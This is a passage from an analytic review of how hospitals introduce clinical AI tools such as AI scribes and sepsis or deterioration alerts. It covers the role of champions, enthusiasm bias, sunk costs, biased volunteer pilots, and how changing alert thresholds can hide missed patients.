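### Did the studies look for harm?

Santos and colleagues found no reports that champions had caused harm. This is weak reassurance, because few of the 35 studies could have detected any. Researchers measured use in 29 studies and patient outcomes in only six. None of the researchers asked the intended users whether the champion's activities had been helpful, or measured whether staff felt under pressure or kept quiet about problems. Only Westrick and colleagues, who studied pharmacies, considered whether anyone had formally evaluated the new service.

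Most of the studies also looked at innovations that experts already recommended, such as vaccination or pain relief for newborn babies, so the researchers could reasonably treat greater use as a success. But greater use of an unreliable AI tool could be harmful.

One result does seem to give reason for caution. Across 533 American hospitals, Bradley and colleagues found that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was highest, at 16.2%, where the only champion was a nurse. It was 0.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with no champion, and 0.9 points lower in those with both a nurse and a physician champion. Santos and colleagues counted the study as positive. If they had counted it as negative, only two of the six studies of patient outcomes would have been positive, and by their own rule they would have rated champions ineffective.

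The nurses are unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. This was another cross-sectional study, and hospitals with poor results may have asked a nurse to improve those results without involving the doctors. Still, a single yes-or-no question about champions would have hidden the difference between these hospitals.

Promoting a tool also takes up paid hours that a nurse champion could spend with patients. Santos and colleagues point out that a different implementation strategy might make better use of that time. They advise hospitals that appoint champions to plan how to evaluate them.

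### How a champion is supposed to work

Shea has proposed a seven-component model to explain why some champions succeed and others don't. It begins with the champion's beliefs about the innovation, such as whether it is better than current practice, fits into the clinic's work and is easy enough to use. These beliefs influence the champion's commitment, which is their willingness to spend time on the innovation and risk some of their reputation on it. Support from the organisation, such as protected time, training and the authority to make decisions, also strengthens commitment.

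Besides commitment, the champion needs experience and confidence, both in using the innovation and in leading change. All three determine performance, or how well the champion carries out the role. Before launch, the role includes explaining why the change is needed and finding money and staff for it. During the rollout, the champion trains colleagues, solves problems and monitors use. If the champion does this well, colleagues come to trust the champion, attend training and give feedback. This engagement produces the final component, impact. Shea suggests measuring impact before launch by whether staff find the innovation acceptable and feel ready for it, and later by adoption, reach, fidelity and cost.

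On a ward installing a deterioration alert, the champion might be a nurse who thinks the alert will catch patients the current system misses. Her manager gives her two hours a week for the work. She has used a similar alert before, so she can show colleagues how to respond to it and can get a faulty screen fixed. Her colleagues see that she is reliable and start acting on the alerts, and fidelity rises. If the manager withdrew the two hours, or if the nurse had never used such an alert, the process could fail at that point even though the ward still had a champion. A survey that asked only whether there was a champion would get the same answer in each case, which may be one reason the results in Santos and colleagues' review are so mixed.

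Shea proposes that a champion's belief in the innovation contributes to impact, but the model has no path from the innovation's results back to the champion's beliefs. The champion does monitor use, but the nurse on the ward could record that her colleagues acknowledge 95% of alerts without learning how many were correct. Shea explicitly assumes that the innovation is still desirable and is not a candidate for de-implementation. That is reasonable in a model of uptake, but when software's accuracy can drift, somebody has to keep checking the assumption, and the model includes no such role.

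Shea acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the model as a whole and that it is not based on a systematic review. Individual studies support some of its links. Bonawitz and colleagues, for example, found that appointed champions in their sample lacked the commitment needed to inspire change. Shea thinks appointed champions can still be committed if they believe in the innovation and have the organisation's support. To test such ideas, researchers would need to replace the yes-or-no question with logs of what champions do and surveys of what their colleagues think of them.

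### How hospitals choose and train champions

Even in randomised trials, champions often receive little preparation for persuading colleagues. In 15 cluster randomised trials of programmes that included a local champion, 12 research teams gave the champions specific training and 11 provided support afterwards. Only two teams covered how to change people's behaviour or an organisation. If a champion has learned how the innovation works but not how to respond to a sceptical consultant, a disappointing trial result is weak evidence of what a better-prepared champion could achieve.

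Published descriptions of champions are often even vaguer outside trials. Lüchinger, Audétat and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, reviewed 41 articles about champions who promoted teamwork between professions, for example through joint ward rounds. Only 23 articles specified how the champions were trained, and eight gave no information on how they were recruited. Where recruitment was described, managers or project leaders had usually picked the champions, although some had volunteered.

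Most of the 41 articles used qualitative methods, and only 16 reported outcomes. Many of these described strong improvements, such as fewer infections or shorter hospital stays. But teams whose project succeeded may be more likely to publish, and most of the projects changed several things at once. Lüchinger and colleagues conclude that little is known about how effective champions are at changing collaborative practice. They also found that many articles named staff turnover as a major barrier, which fits what happened in the Indian neonatal unit.

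### Champions in AI-scribe rollouts

Researchers have started to recommend champions for AI tools as well. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a qualitative study, suggests that peer champions could show colleagues how to use such a tool and build their confidence, but it did not test the idea. The most detailed accounts of champions in AI rollouts so far concern AI scribes, which some health systems have given to thousands of clinicians within months.

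In March 2025, the Cleveland Clinic began rolling out an ambient AI scribe to its outpatient clinicians. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, describe the rollout in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. The vendor held live online training three times a day, and clinicians had to complete training before they could use the scribe. A physician super user or one of the clinic's senior informatics doctors joined every session. Department heads received prepared messages for their staff and a dashboard showing their department's progress with training and onboarding. The contract with the vendor set milestones for the number of clinicians onboarded in each of four waves. Several groups, including a vendor with a commercial interest in the result, therefore shared the work that Shea assigns to a champion.

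The rollout was a success by the clinic's own measures. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended training and 4,826 went on to use the scribe at least once. After a year, established users, defined as those who had used the scribe at least 50 times, were recording 70% of their eligible consultations with it. As Merlino and colleagues argue, this is a more demanding measure than counting everyone who has ever tried the tool, but it excludes clinicians who tried it and soon gave up. The clinic and the vendor also set standards for the content of notes, but Merlino and colleagues do not report how many notes contained errors.

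Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville relied more directly on champions. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that the centre first recruited a small group of enthusiastic clinicians for a pilot. It looked for people who had credibility with colleagues, were willing to put in time and wanted to improve how they wrote notes, whether or not they were early adopters of technology. Many were heads of department, and they described their experiences to other leaders, who then promoted the scribe to their own staff. In January 2025 the centre switched the scribe on for more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day.

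Ten weeks later, 1,223 clinicians had tried the scribe, and it contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. This figure is not directly comparable with Cleveland's 70%, because it includes the notes of clinicians who never used the scribe. Wright and colleagues felt that the champions had helped, but every department got the scribe at once and there was no comparison group without champions.

Evidence on the quality of the notes came from a survey that 22.1% of users answered. Of these, 79.0% thought the scribe had improved their documentation and 9.1% thought it had made it worse. Wright and colleagues did not assess quality objectively, and they warn that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The centre found no safety events through its help desk and incident reports, but staff can only report mistakes they have noticed.

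McLeod Health paid more attention to the quality of notes before it chose a product. Four vendors' scribes recorded simulated consultations, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. The vendor with the best notes scored 57 points and the runner-up 44. McLeod Health chose the runner-up because doctors and technical staff preferred its extra functions and how it worked with the hospital's records.

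Once the pilot had begun, most measures concerned time, income and satisfaction. Doctors rated the scribe's accuracy at a median of 7.5 out of 10, but the hospitals did no audits beyond their standard processes. Frost and colleagues also excluded from the analysis 16 of the 39 active participants who did not meet the minimum requirements for use. Those 16 could have included clinicians who had found too many errors to make the scribe worthwhile.

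To spread the scribe further, McLeod Health made 12 videos of doctors describing their good experiences with it. Frost and colleagues judged that peer influence worked better than formal training, although they did not test one against the other. They report an adoption rate of 81% across the wider rollout.

Uptake is worth measuring because a scribe cannot reduce paperwork if nobody uses it, and because doctors can judge well whether it saves them time. Frost and colleagues assumed that doctors would adopt the scribe if it was valuable. That is plausible when the scribe has benefits doctors notice, but much less so when it makes errors they miss. Maw and colleagues argue that AI's impact will depend on how well hospitals implement it and how well it fits their work, and that rates of use are a poor guide to either.

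These rates don't distinguish doctors who choose not to use a tool from those who have never heard of it. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors at the University of California, Davis, including seven who had never used the scribe and nine who used it for no more than ten notes a week. Some had sensible reasons for holding back. The scribe left out medical history that nobody had mentioned aloud, and correcting its drafts could take longer than writing a note from scratch.

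Some willing users of the scribe were not careful with it. One doctor admitted to trusting it perhaps too much, and another presumed that it understood Pashto but could not check. Others had begun to doubt the notes they received from colleagues. One described a note in which a primary care doctor appeared to recommend treatment that would normally require a surgical specialist, probably because the scribe had added the recommendation and the doctor had not removed it. Each of these notes would still have counted towards the scribe's rate of use. Ketchersid and colleagues cannot say how common such mistakes are, because they conducted only 25 interviews, all at one institution.

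## How can enthusiasm and peer pressure distort judgement of a tool?

People committed to a tool tend to overrate its benefits and discount its failures, which is known as enthusiasm bias. Peer pressure can spread the same misjudgement to colleagues with no stake in the tool, because few people like to be the only one with doubts. Most of the evidence comes from other technologies, company projects and laboratory experiments. Two recent interview studies describe social pressure around clinical AI, but they cannot show how often this pressure has led a hospital to misjudge a tool.

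### When a project becomes part of someone's identity

For *The role of the organizational champion in achieving health system change*, Hendy and Barlow (2012) spent three years observing and interviewing staff in three English health and social care organisations. All three were introducing remote care, which uses devices such as fall detectors to support people in their own homes. The champions were highly effective as long as the work involved only small, separate groups. They identified strongly with remote care, motivated colleagues and took on tasks outside their normal roles.

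Problems began when the organisations wanted to extend the service. Hendy and Barlow found that champions felt threatened when asked to share their work. Some resisted, and remote care did not spread. Hendy and Barlow therefore caution against leaving a change in the hands of a few people.

*Managers' Identification with and Adoption of Telehealthcare* (2014) describes how such projects went at five English organisations, to which it gives invented names.

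| Site | Who led the work | Funding, 2006–2008 | Users, June 2006 | Users, June 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newhall | Outside consultants | £0.39 million | 400 | 2,401 |
| Canton | Newly recruited managers, later supported by respected insiders | £1.99 million | 310 | 1,450 |
| Dinham | A manager whose colleagues doubted his ability | £0.93 million | 140 | 710 |
| Sunning | Three managers in succession | £0.61 million | 300 | 260 |
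| Samridge | A committed manager with a loyal team | £1.48 million | 300 | 233 |

Samridge had the second-largest budget and an experienced manager, whom the study calls Mark. He had run the service himself and told the researchers that it would collapse without him. When the organisation decided to expand the service, he lost sole control and said he was no longer sure he believed in the work. His team took his side and stopped trying to involve other staff. User numbers fell by 22%.

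Mark said his faith in remote care fell when he lost control of it. He also objected that the expanded service needed more staff on the ground. He may have been right, but his colleagues would have found it hard to separate that objection from his resentment at losing control. The champion of an AI tool could change in the same way, praising it while it is a personal project and criticising it once the IT department takes over. This is an inference, because the study was about sensors and home monitors.

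Newhall began with the least money and had the largest increase in users. Its consultants had no attachment to the old way of working, and the organisation planned from the start to hand the service over from them to ordinary staff. But Newhall also had a widely respected chief executive and secured another £4 million in 2008, so the consultants may not be the only reason for the increase.

The number of users also fell at Sunning, where nearly all staff had to reapply for their jobs during a reorganisation and few cared about remote care. Hendy, Barlow and Crysanthanki (2011), in *Implementing remote care in the UK*, concluded from research at nine sites that both too much and too little identification with a project can hold back change.

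### Why people persist with a failing project

Escalation of commitment means putting more money or effort into a course of action that is failing. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division received the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then heard how that division had performed and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it. Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the division about $13 million. The other groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. Staw's explanation was that people invest more to justify their original decision.

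Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's findings. It is therefore uncertain how much choosing a project affects a person's later judgement of it.

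The evidence is better for the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for IT projects than for others.

Suppose a hospital has spent £400,000 installing a prediction model that costs £100,000 a year to run and brings benefits worth £60,000 a year. Stopping would leave the hospital £40,000 a year better off. It can't recover the £400,000 whether or not it stops, but the managers who approved that spending may find it hard to ignore.

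Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information systems auditors about real projects. They estimated that 30% to 40% of IT projects escalate to some degree. The completion effect, in which people become keener to continue as the end seems near, best distinguished these projects from the rest. The auditors were describing past projects, so knowing how a project had ended may have influenced their answers. If the completion effect also applies to hospitals, a team that has installed an AI tool on nine of ten wards may be especially reluctant to stop before the tenth.

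Even a clear negative assessment may not end a project quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes a Californian child-support system that an independent firm assessed in January 1997. The firm concluded that the system's problems would probably never be solved, but the state's chief information officer did not cancel it until November, after more than five years of work and an estimated cost of up to $345 million.

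Whole organisations can share this reluctance. In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003), the management researcher Isabelle Royer examined failed innovations at two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building-materials company Lafarge. She attributed the long delay in stopping them mainly to collective belief in the products. A champion's faith spread to other managers, whose confidence reassured everyone else. They saw disappointing results as temporary setbacks.

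Royer argued that companies need exit champions as well as project champions. An exit champion demands hard evidence about a project and, if the evidence is poor, argues for ending it. This person needs credibility, a good knowledge of the project, and the nerve to become unpopular with its team. On a ward that uses a deterioration alert, the exit champion might be a senior nurse who asks what share of the alerts were correct and keeps asking until someone finds out.

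Royer's evidence for this idea is limited because she studied two manufacturers and chose projects that had failed, so the optimists in her cases were bound to be wrong. The same collective belief might have looked like determination in a project that eventually succeeded.

### The assumption that new tools should spread

Researchers can be too enthusiastic as well. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations*, criticised his own field for pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it. He attributed the bias partly to funding, because organisations that promote innovations often pay for the research. The bias also arises because successful innovations are easier to study, since they have plenty of adopters to interview and rejected ones leave few traces.

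*Managers' Identification with and Adoption of Telehealthcare* judged success by the number of users, and so classed Samridge, where users fell from 300 to 233, as a failure. Yet it also acknowledges that England's large randomised trial of telehealthcare had produced mixed results. The fall in users was clearly a setback for the programme, but it may not have harmed patients.

Theories of how champions work can contain the same assumption. Weiner, Meza and colleagues propose in *Changing hearts and minds* (2024) that champions overcome inertia, indifference and resistance by winning colleagues over to a shared vision. They also propose that opinion leaders help uncertain colleagues form a positive attitude towards an innovation by sharing their own experience of it. Expert panels rated these explanations as plausible.

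Like Shea's model of champions, the theory suits practices that good trials already support, because resisting them is usually a mistake. But when nobody yet knows how accurate an AI tool is on a particular ward, a colleague who resists it may have noticed a real fault.

### How comparison with colleagues changes behaviour

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested peer comparison in a randomised trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The trial covered prescribing for colds and similar infections, for which antibiotics do no good, at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In the practices assigned to peer comparison, clinicians received a monthly email that compared their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best-performing tenth of colleagues and told them whether they were a "top performer".

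Unnecessary prescribing in these practices fell from 19.9% of visits to 3.7% over 18 months. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, possibly because clinicians there knew that researchers were watching. Meeker and colleagues attributed a fall of 5.2 percentage points to the emails. Some practices instead required clinicians to type a reason for each antibiotic into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. This requirement reduced prescribing by 7.0 percentage points relative to the control practices.

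The emails helped because the researchers already knew which prescriptions were unnecessary. Comparing clinicians on how much they use an AI tool is riskier, since it could increase the use of a bad tool as easily as a good one. Nurses ranked by the share of alerts they acknowledge would probably acknowledge more alerts, including false ones. However, ranking doctors by how many errors they find in an AI scribe's drafts would push them to read the drafts more carefully.

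Both predictions extrapolate from a trial that did not involve AI. Meeker and colleagues measured what clinicians did, and people can follow their peers' example without changing their minds.

### Social pressure around clinical AI

For *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026), Dong, Xia and colleagues interviewed 11 nurse managers from seven regions. One said that people who think differently from those around them can feel like the odd one out. Another said that bonuses would encourage nurses to improve their AI skills. A third recommended letting interested nurses try the tools first and then lead their colleagues. One manager wanted to make AI compulsory for some tasks, but Dong and colleagues warn that doing this before a tool is mature could provoke resistance.

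One interviewee also said that some nurses would rather talk to their peers about what was wrong than approach the head nurse. If this is common, the manager who decides whether to keep a tool may hear less criticism of it than anyone else on the ward.

Dong and colleagues classified each factor by whether it helped or hindered implementation. They rated shared expectations among nurses as a strong help and placed informal communication under a heading they rated as a weak barrier. These ratings make sense if the goal is to get nurses to use AI. But for someone trying to find out whether the AI works, pressure to conform is a problem, and complaints between colleagues are useful information.

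Some managers had ready explanations for poor performance. One expected false alarms to become rarer as the system gathered more data. That may happen if the supplier retrains the model, but a fixed model does not improve just by processing more patients. Another manager said nurses often noticed a patient's deterioration before the AI detected it. She thought this was probably because her hospital had so many nurses at the bedside. Even if she was right, the tool may add little in her unit.

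These accounts come from managers, who can only guess at what their nurses feel. Dong and colleagues suggest that managers may also view AI more favourably than frontline staff do.

Doctors in Ketchersid and colleagues' study of an AI scribe in California could choose whether to use it, but all 25 interviewees expected AI to become ubiquitous in health care. Several who did not use the scribe thought they would eventually have to. A doctor who believes this may see little point in arguing against a poor tool.

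Money can also affect opinions. One doctor thought that without the scribe the clinic would schedule fewer patients, which would lower the doctor's productivity score. Others feared that managers would use the time saved to make them see more patients. These concerns could lead doctors to like or dislike the scribe regardless of how accurate its notes are.

Researchers may also have a stake in their findings. Two of the four people who analysed the interviews held leadership roles in digital health, and Ketchersid and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made their interpretation more favourable. To reduce this risk, they had someone without such a role conduct the interviews.

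Both studies give direct evidence that clinicians and managers perceive social pressure around AI, but neither tested whether that pressure, or the money, changed how anyone assessed a tool.

### How volunteers mislead a pilot

A pilot can mislead a hospital even if every participant reports honestly. Suppose a hospital has 100 clinicians, 20 of whom are enthusiastic about an AI scribe. These 20 type slowly, hold long consultations and are happy to change how they work, so the scribe saves each of them 30 minutes a day. It would save each of the other 80 only 5 minutes.

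| Group | Clinicians | Minutes saved per clinician per day | Total minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Other clinicians | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Everyone | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the 20 enthusiasts volunteer for the pilot, they save 30 minutes a day, but staff in the full rollout save an average of only 10 minutes. The pilot's measurement was correct only for people like the volunteers.

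The difference can reverse the decision. Suppose each licence costs as much as 15 minutes of a clinician's time per day. In the pilot, the scribe appears to save twice its cost. In the full rollout, the hospital pays the equivalent of 1,500 minutes a day to save 1,000. It would do better to buy licences only for the 20 enthusiasts.

Later figures may not reveal the mistake. If the other 80 clinicians stop using the scribe, a dashboard that covers only active users will still show a saving of 30 minutes, even though the average across all 100 licences is 6 minutes.

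Choosing the 20 participants at random would largely solve the problem. On average, the group would contain four enthusiasts and 16 others, and the measured saving would be 10 minutes. The result would vary by chance, but it would nearly always fall between about 6 and 14 minutes. Some of those chosen would refuse to take part, and the hospital would have to count them as saving no time, because leaving them out would again limit the measurement to volunteers.

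The numbers are invented, but hospitals do choose pilot users this way, as Vanderbilt did for its scribe. The benefits of a scribe also vary widely between doctors. Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed one doctor who no longer had to write notes from scratch at night after putting a child to bed, and another who gave the scribe back because it slowed the work down. Some clinicians therefore lose time by using a scribe.

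Hendy and colleagues saw related problems in remote care. They found that pilots left the new practice to a small, keen group, and they doubted that lessons from 25 users would apply to 5,000. One person they interviewed complained that such groups liked to hold on to "their own little kingdoms". A pilot with volunteers can still show whether a tool is usable at all and is a cheap way to find obvious faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how much everyone else would benefit.

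### What commitment is good for, and how sceptics go wrong

Many useful innovations would fail without a persistent champion. *The role of scientific evidence in decisions to adopt complex innovations* examined five innovations in cancer care in Nova Scotia, including a PET scanner. Champions were critical to the adoption of all five, even where the scientific evidence was strong. In three cases, growing evidence had turned people into champions, so their enthusiasm was partly a result of good judgement. Champions also collected local data to demonstrate the innovation's value. This work was necessary, but someone who wants a particular answer is not the ideal person to do it, especially when a tool starts to fail.

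AI tools can also need patience, as the kidney model with the file-format fault did. Some of the Californian doctors made the scribe work better by announcing each new topic aloud or by reciting the patient's history before entering the room. One began with little trust in the scribe and gained confidence through use. But persisting with a tool feels much the same whether or not its fault can be repaired. The kidney team had a measurement that would have shown if the repair had failed.

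Sceptics can misjudge a tool too. At Dinham, the number of people using remote care rose fivefold in two years, yet staff lost confidence in the technology because they had lost confidence in the manager. In *Communities of practice for implementing methods to reduce involuntary care*, a study of care for people with intellectual disabilities, a policymaker describes a champion who always did what the manager asked. The team excluded her and rejected everything she proposed. Her colleagues were judging proposals by who made them, which is no more reliable than trusting a tool because a popular doctor likes it.

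Sceptics of AI may also reject a tool before they have learned to use it. Ketchersid and colleagues note that the scribe's 11-minute training video covered many of the difficulties doctors complained about, but some doctors could not remember watching it. Several doctors who had never used the scribe said their existing way of writing notes was already efficient, which may well have been true, but they had not compared it with using the scribe.

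Supporters of a tool may dismiss its critics too quickly. In *Implementing a Digital Physical Activity Intervention for Older Adults*, people promoting an exercise programme described opponents as "anti-champions", and one advised going around and above those known for defending their territory. Some opponents were openly rude, but supporters only suspected others of obstruction. Even a hostile critic can be right about a fault. If a nurse objects that most of an AI tool's alerts are wrong, the hospital can check the last 50 alerts, regardless of the nurse's motives.

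## When does local adaptation make an AI tool safer, and when does it hide failure?

If a hospital checks a nurse's complaint and finds that most of an AI tool's alerts are wrong, it can change the tool instead of removing it. Local adaptation means any change a site makes to the tool, its alert threshold, who uses it or the workflow around it. An adaptation makes a tool safer when it corrects a mismatch between the tool and the hospital, and someone then retests whatever the change could have made worse. It hides failure when it removes the signs of a fault, such as complaints about false alarms, without fixing the fault.

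### Fidelity against adaptation

Supporters of fidelity argue that staff should deliver an intervention as its designers tested it, because the original evidence may not apply to a changed version, while supporters of adaptation reply that it has to suit the people who use it. *The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) cites evidence for both views, much of it from mental health care. Changes that make an intervention fit patients better can improve engagement and clinical results, but removing key elements may make it less effective.

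Stirman and colleagues call a change fidelity-consistent if it preserves the core elements that make the intervention work. They also have an "unknown" category for cases where neither theory nor evidence shows whether an element is core.

Many changes to AI tools belong in that category at first, partly because leaving a setting alone can also alter what a tool does. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The cut-off score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all hospital visits, but 18 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that used the same cut-off for both groups would keep the setting constant but get quite different performance.

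### Recording a change

FRAME is a scheme for recording eight facts about a change. The table applies it to an invented case in which a hospital raises the threshold of its deterioration alert.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| When and how it happened | Three months after launch, at a meeting about complaints |
| Planned or reactive | Reactive |
| Who decided | The head of nursing and the IT lead |
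| What changed | The alert threshold |
| Who it applies to | All adult inpatients |
| Type of change | Fewer patients flagged, same model |
| Relationship to fidelity | Unknown until someone counts the missed patients |
| Reason | To reduce false alarms on understaffed wards |

In FRAME, a "modification" is any change, and an "adaptation" is a planned modification. The reason for a modification is worth recording because one made to save money may have different effects from one made to suit patients better.

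The record's accuracy depends on the reports that go into it. Stirman and colleagues warn that staff may not realise they have changed anything, or may be reluctant to admit dropping a key element. Direct observation finds more changes but takes a lot of work. A hospital's software can log a new threshold automatically, but it will probably not log a nurse's decision to wait half an hour before acting on an alert.

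### What to retest

Each kind of change calls for different evidence.

| Change | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|
| Recalibration | Calibration, and the number of flags and missed patients at the current threshold |
| Retraining | A full test on new local data, then a silent run |
| New threshold | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and workload |
| New group of patients | All accuracy measures, for that group separately |
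| New users | A small release to see whether they understand the output and act on it |
| New workflow | The share of flags that staff act on, and the time from flag to treatment |

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks, usually without changing how the model ranks patients. The AUROC then stays the same, so it cannot show whether recalibration worked. Retraining effectively produces a new model. Mass General Brigham trained the Epic model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits from 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89, slightly better than the 0.84 to 0.88 the vendor had found elsewhere.

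Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was merely detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a common step in investigating sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Even with local training, at least half of the model's flags were false alarms at every threshold.

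Some hospitals cannot retrain or recalibrate a model. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out that a vendor's licence may forbid it. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to tell a real change in performance from chance.

Davis and colleagues also report that Vanderbilt University Medical Center extended a suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients. In the model's first year, staff would have had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. After the extension, in February 2021, the number rose to 136, so positive predictive value fell from about 5% to 0.7%. Among the original group, the number was still only 22. The model had barely deteriorated, but the hospital was now using it on people at much lower risk. Davis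 and colleagues think the wider use may still be feasible, provided the hospital accounts for the extra screening.

### A higher threshold and fewer complaints

Changing the alert threshold is one of the easiest adaptations. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 admissions and 50 deteriorations raises its threshold because nurses are tired of false alarms.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
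| Flags | 135 | 60 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 | 35 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 42% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

False alarms fall by almost two-thirds, which gives staff less reason to complain, but the model now misses half of the patients who deteriorate. Staff notice every false alarm but get no alert when the model misses a patient. If a dashboard shows only the number of flags and the positive predictive value, the tool will seem to have improved.

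The hospital no longer receives 75 flags, 15 of which were correct. It has therefore decided, perhaps without realising it, that checking five patients to find one who is deteriorating is not worth a nurse's time.

That decision could still be right if the nurses were overwhelmed. Suppose they acted on only half of the original alerts, correct or not, and so helped 20 of the 40 patients flagged correctly. If they act on 90% of the alerts at the higher threshold, they will help 22 or 23 of the 25 flagged correctly, a slight improvement. But if they had been acting on 80% of the original alerts, they would have helped 32 patients, and the change means fewer get help. The hospital cannot tell whether the change helped unless it measures how often nurses act on alerts before and after it, as well as counting missed patients.

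The figures from Mass General Brigham show a similar trade-off on a larger scale. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, 11% of flags were correct, compared with about 20% at a higher threshold that caught 60% of cases. The study included 5,832 sepsis cases, so moving to the higher threshold would cut flagged visits from about 42,000 to about 17,500 but raise missed cases from about 1,000 to about 2,300.

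Raising the threshold can also hide drift. If the model gets worse and more of its flags are wrong, a higher threshold may restore the old positive predictive value while sensitivity falls even further.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts which emergency patients will develop sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes its development and launch. Earlier alerts at the hospital had tired staff without improving outcomes, so the team sent the new ones to rapid response nurses, who care for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse monitored the emergency department remotely on a tablet, read the records of high-risk patients and phoned the doctor in charge.

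A committee approved the official changes to this workflow. At first, for example, the nurse phoned a charge nurse in the emergency department, who was supposed to pass on treatment reminders. The committee then had the calls go directly to the bedside nurse.

The rapid response nurses made other changes themselves. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. Nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change and mentioned details from the record to show that they had read it. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, nurses also asked doctors how they were to judge the doctors' mood. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the nurses were mending working relationships and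 routines that the tool had disrupted. They argue that such work is essential but often hidden and undervalued.

Repair work can also make it hard to tell how much the tool contributes. In a summary of the study, Alexandrine Royer (2020) reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds, rather than because of the alerts. If so, a hospital that installed the same model but sent its alerts straight to doctors might see little benefit.

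The emergency doctors trusted the model less than the nurses did. Some described false alarms, and one recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Another said a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures. The model's inputs include doctors' actions, such as giving antibiotics. Including these actions had improved its measured performance in earlier work. Some alerts may therefore have added nothing to what doctors already suspected.

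In the invented hospital, good nurses can mask the model's false alarms. Suppose a nurse reads the records of all 135 flagged patients and calls doctors for 60 of them, 38 of whom do deteriorate. The doctors receive as many alerts as they would under the higher threshold, but 63% of the alerts are correct, and only two of the flagged patients who deteriorate go without a call. This is a much safer adaptation than raising the threshold. But the model's positive predictive value is still 30%, and the doctors will discover this only if the nurse leaves or has no time to read the records.

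Nurses' caution can also conceal delays. Some waited for more information to appear in the record before they called about a high-risk patient, even though the model could make good predictions within an hour of arrival. An audit that recorded only when treatment began could not show whether the alert or the call was late. To find out, a hospital would need to record when each flag appeared, what the nurse decided and when the nurse called.

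According to Sendak and colleagues, the committee's weekly reports covered the number of patients and how many received the recommended tests and antibiotics on time, but not sensitivity or positive predictive value. Before launch, clinical leaders had checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases, which could reveal false alarms but not missed patients. As a safeguard, however, a separate set of rules searched every five minutes for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis.

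The model still ranked patients well, including in another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in Summa Health's emergency departments and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

### Adapting a scribe in Singapore

The National University Health System in Singapore made its adaptations more systematically. It built its own AI scribe, MediVoice, because national rules on storing health data prevented it from using commercial products. The team tested the scribe from October 2024 in four Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles (Sumner, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *The MediVoice implementation journey*). In each cycle, a team plans a test, runs it, studies the results and decides what to change. FRAME counts changes made this way as planned, even when an unexpected problem prompted them.

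Each of the four cycles lasted one to four weeks. The first involved six doctors, the second eight doctors, the third 29 nurses and the fourth 30 users. The team made simple changes after each cycle and saved complex ones for a new version. The scribe was slow at first but became faster in later versions. It worked well in English, Mandarin and Malay but less well in Hokkien and Cantonese. It also performed poorly when people wore masks or switched between languages.

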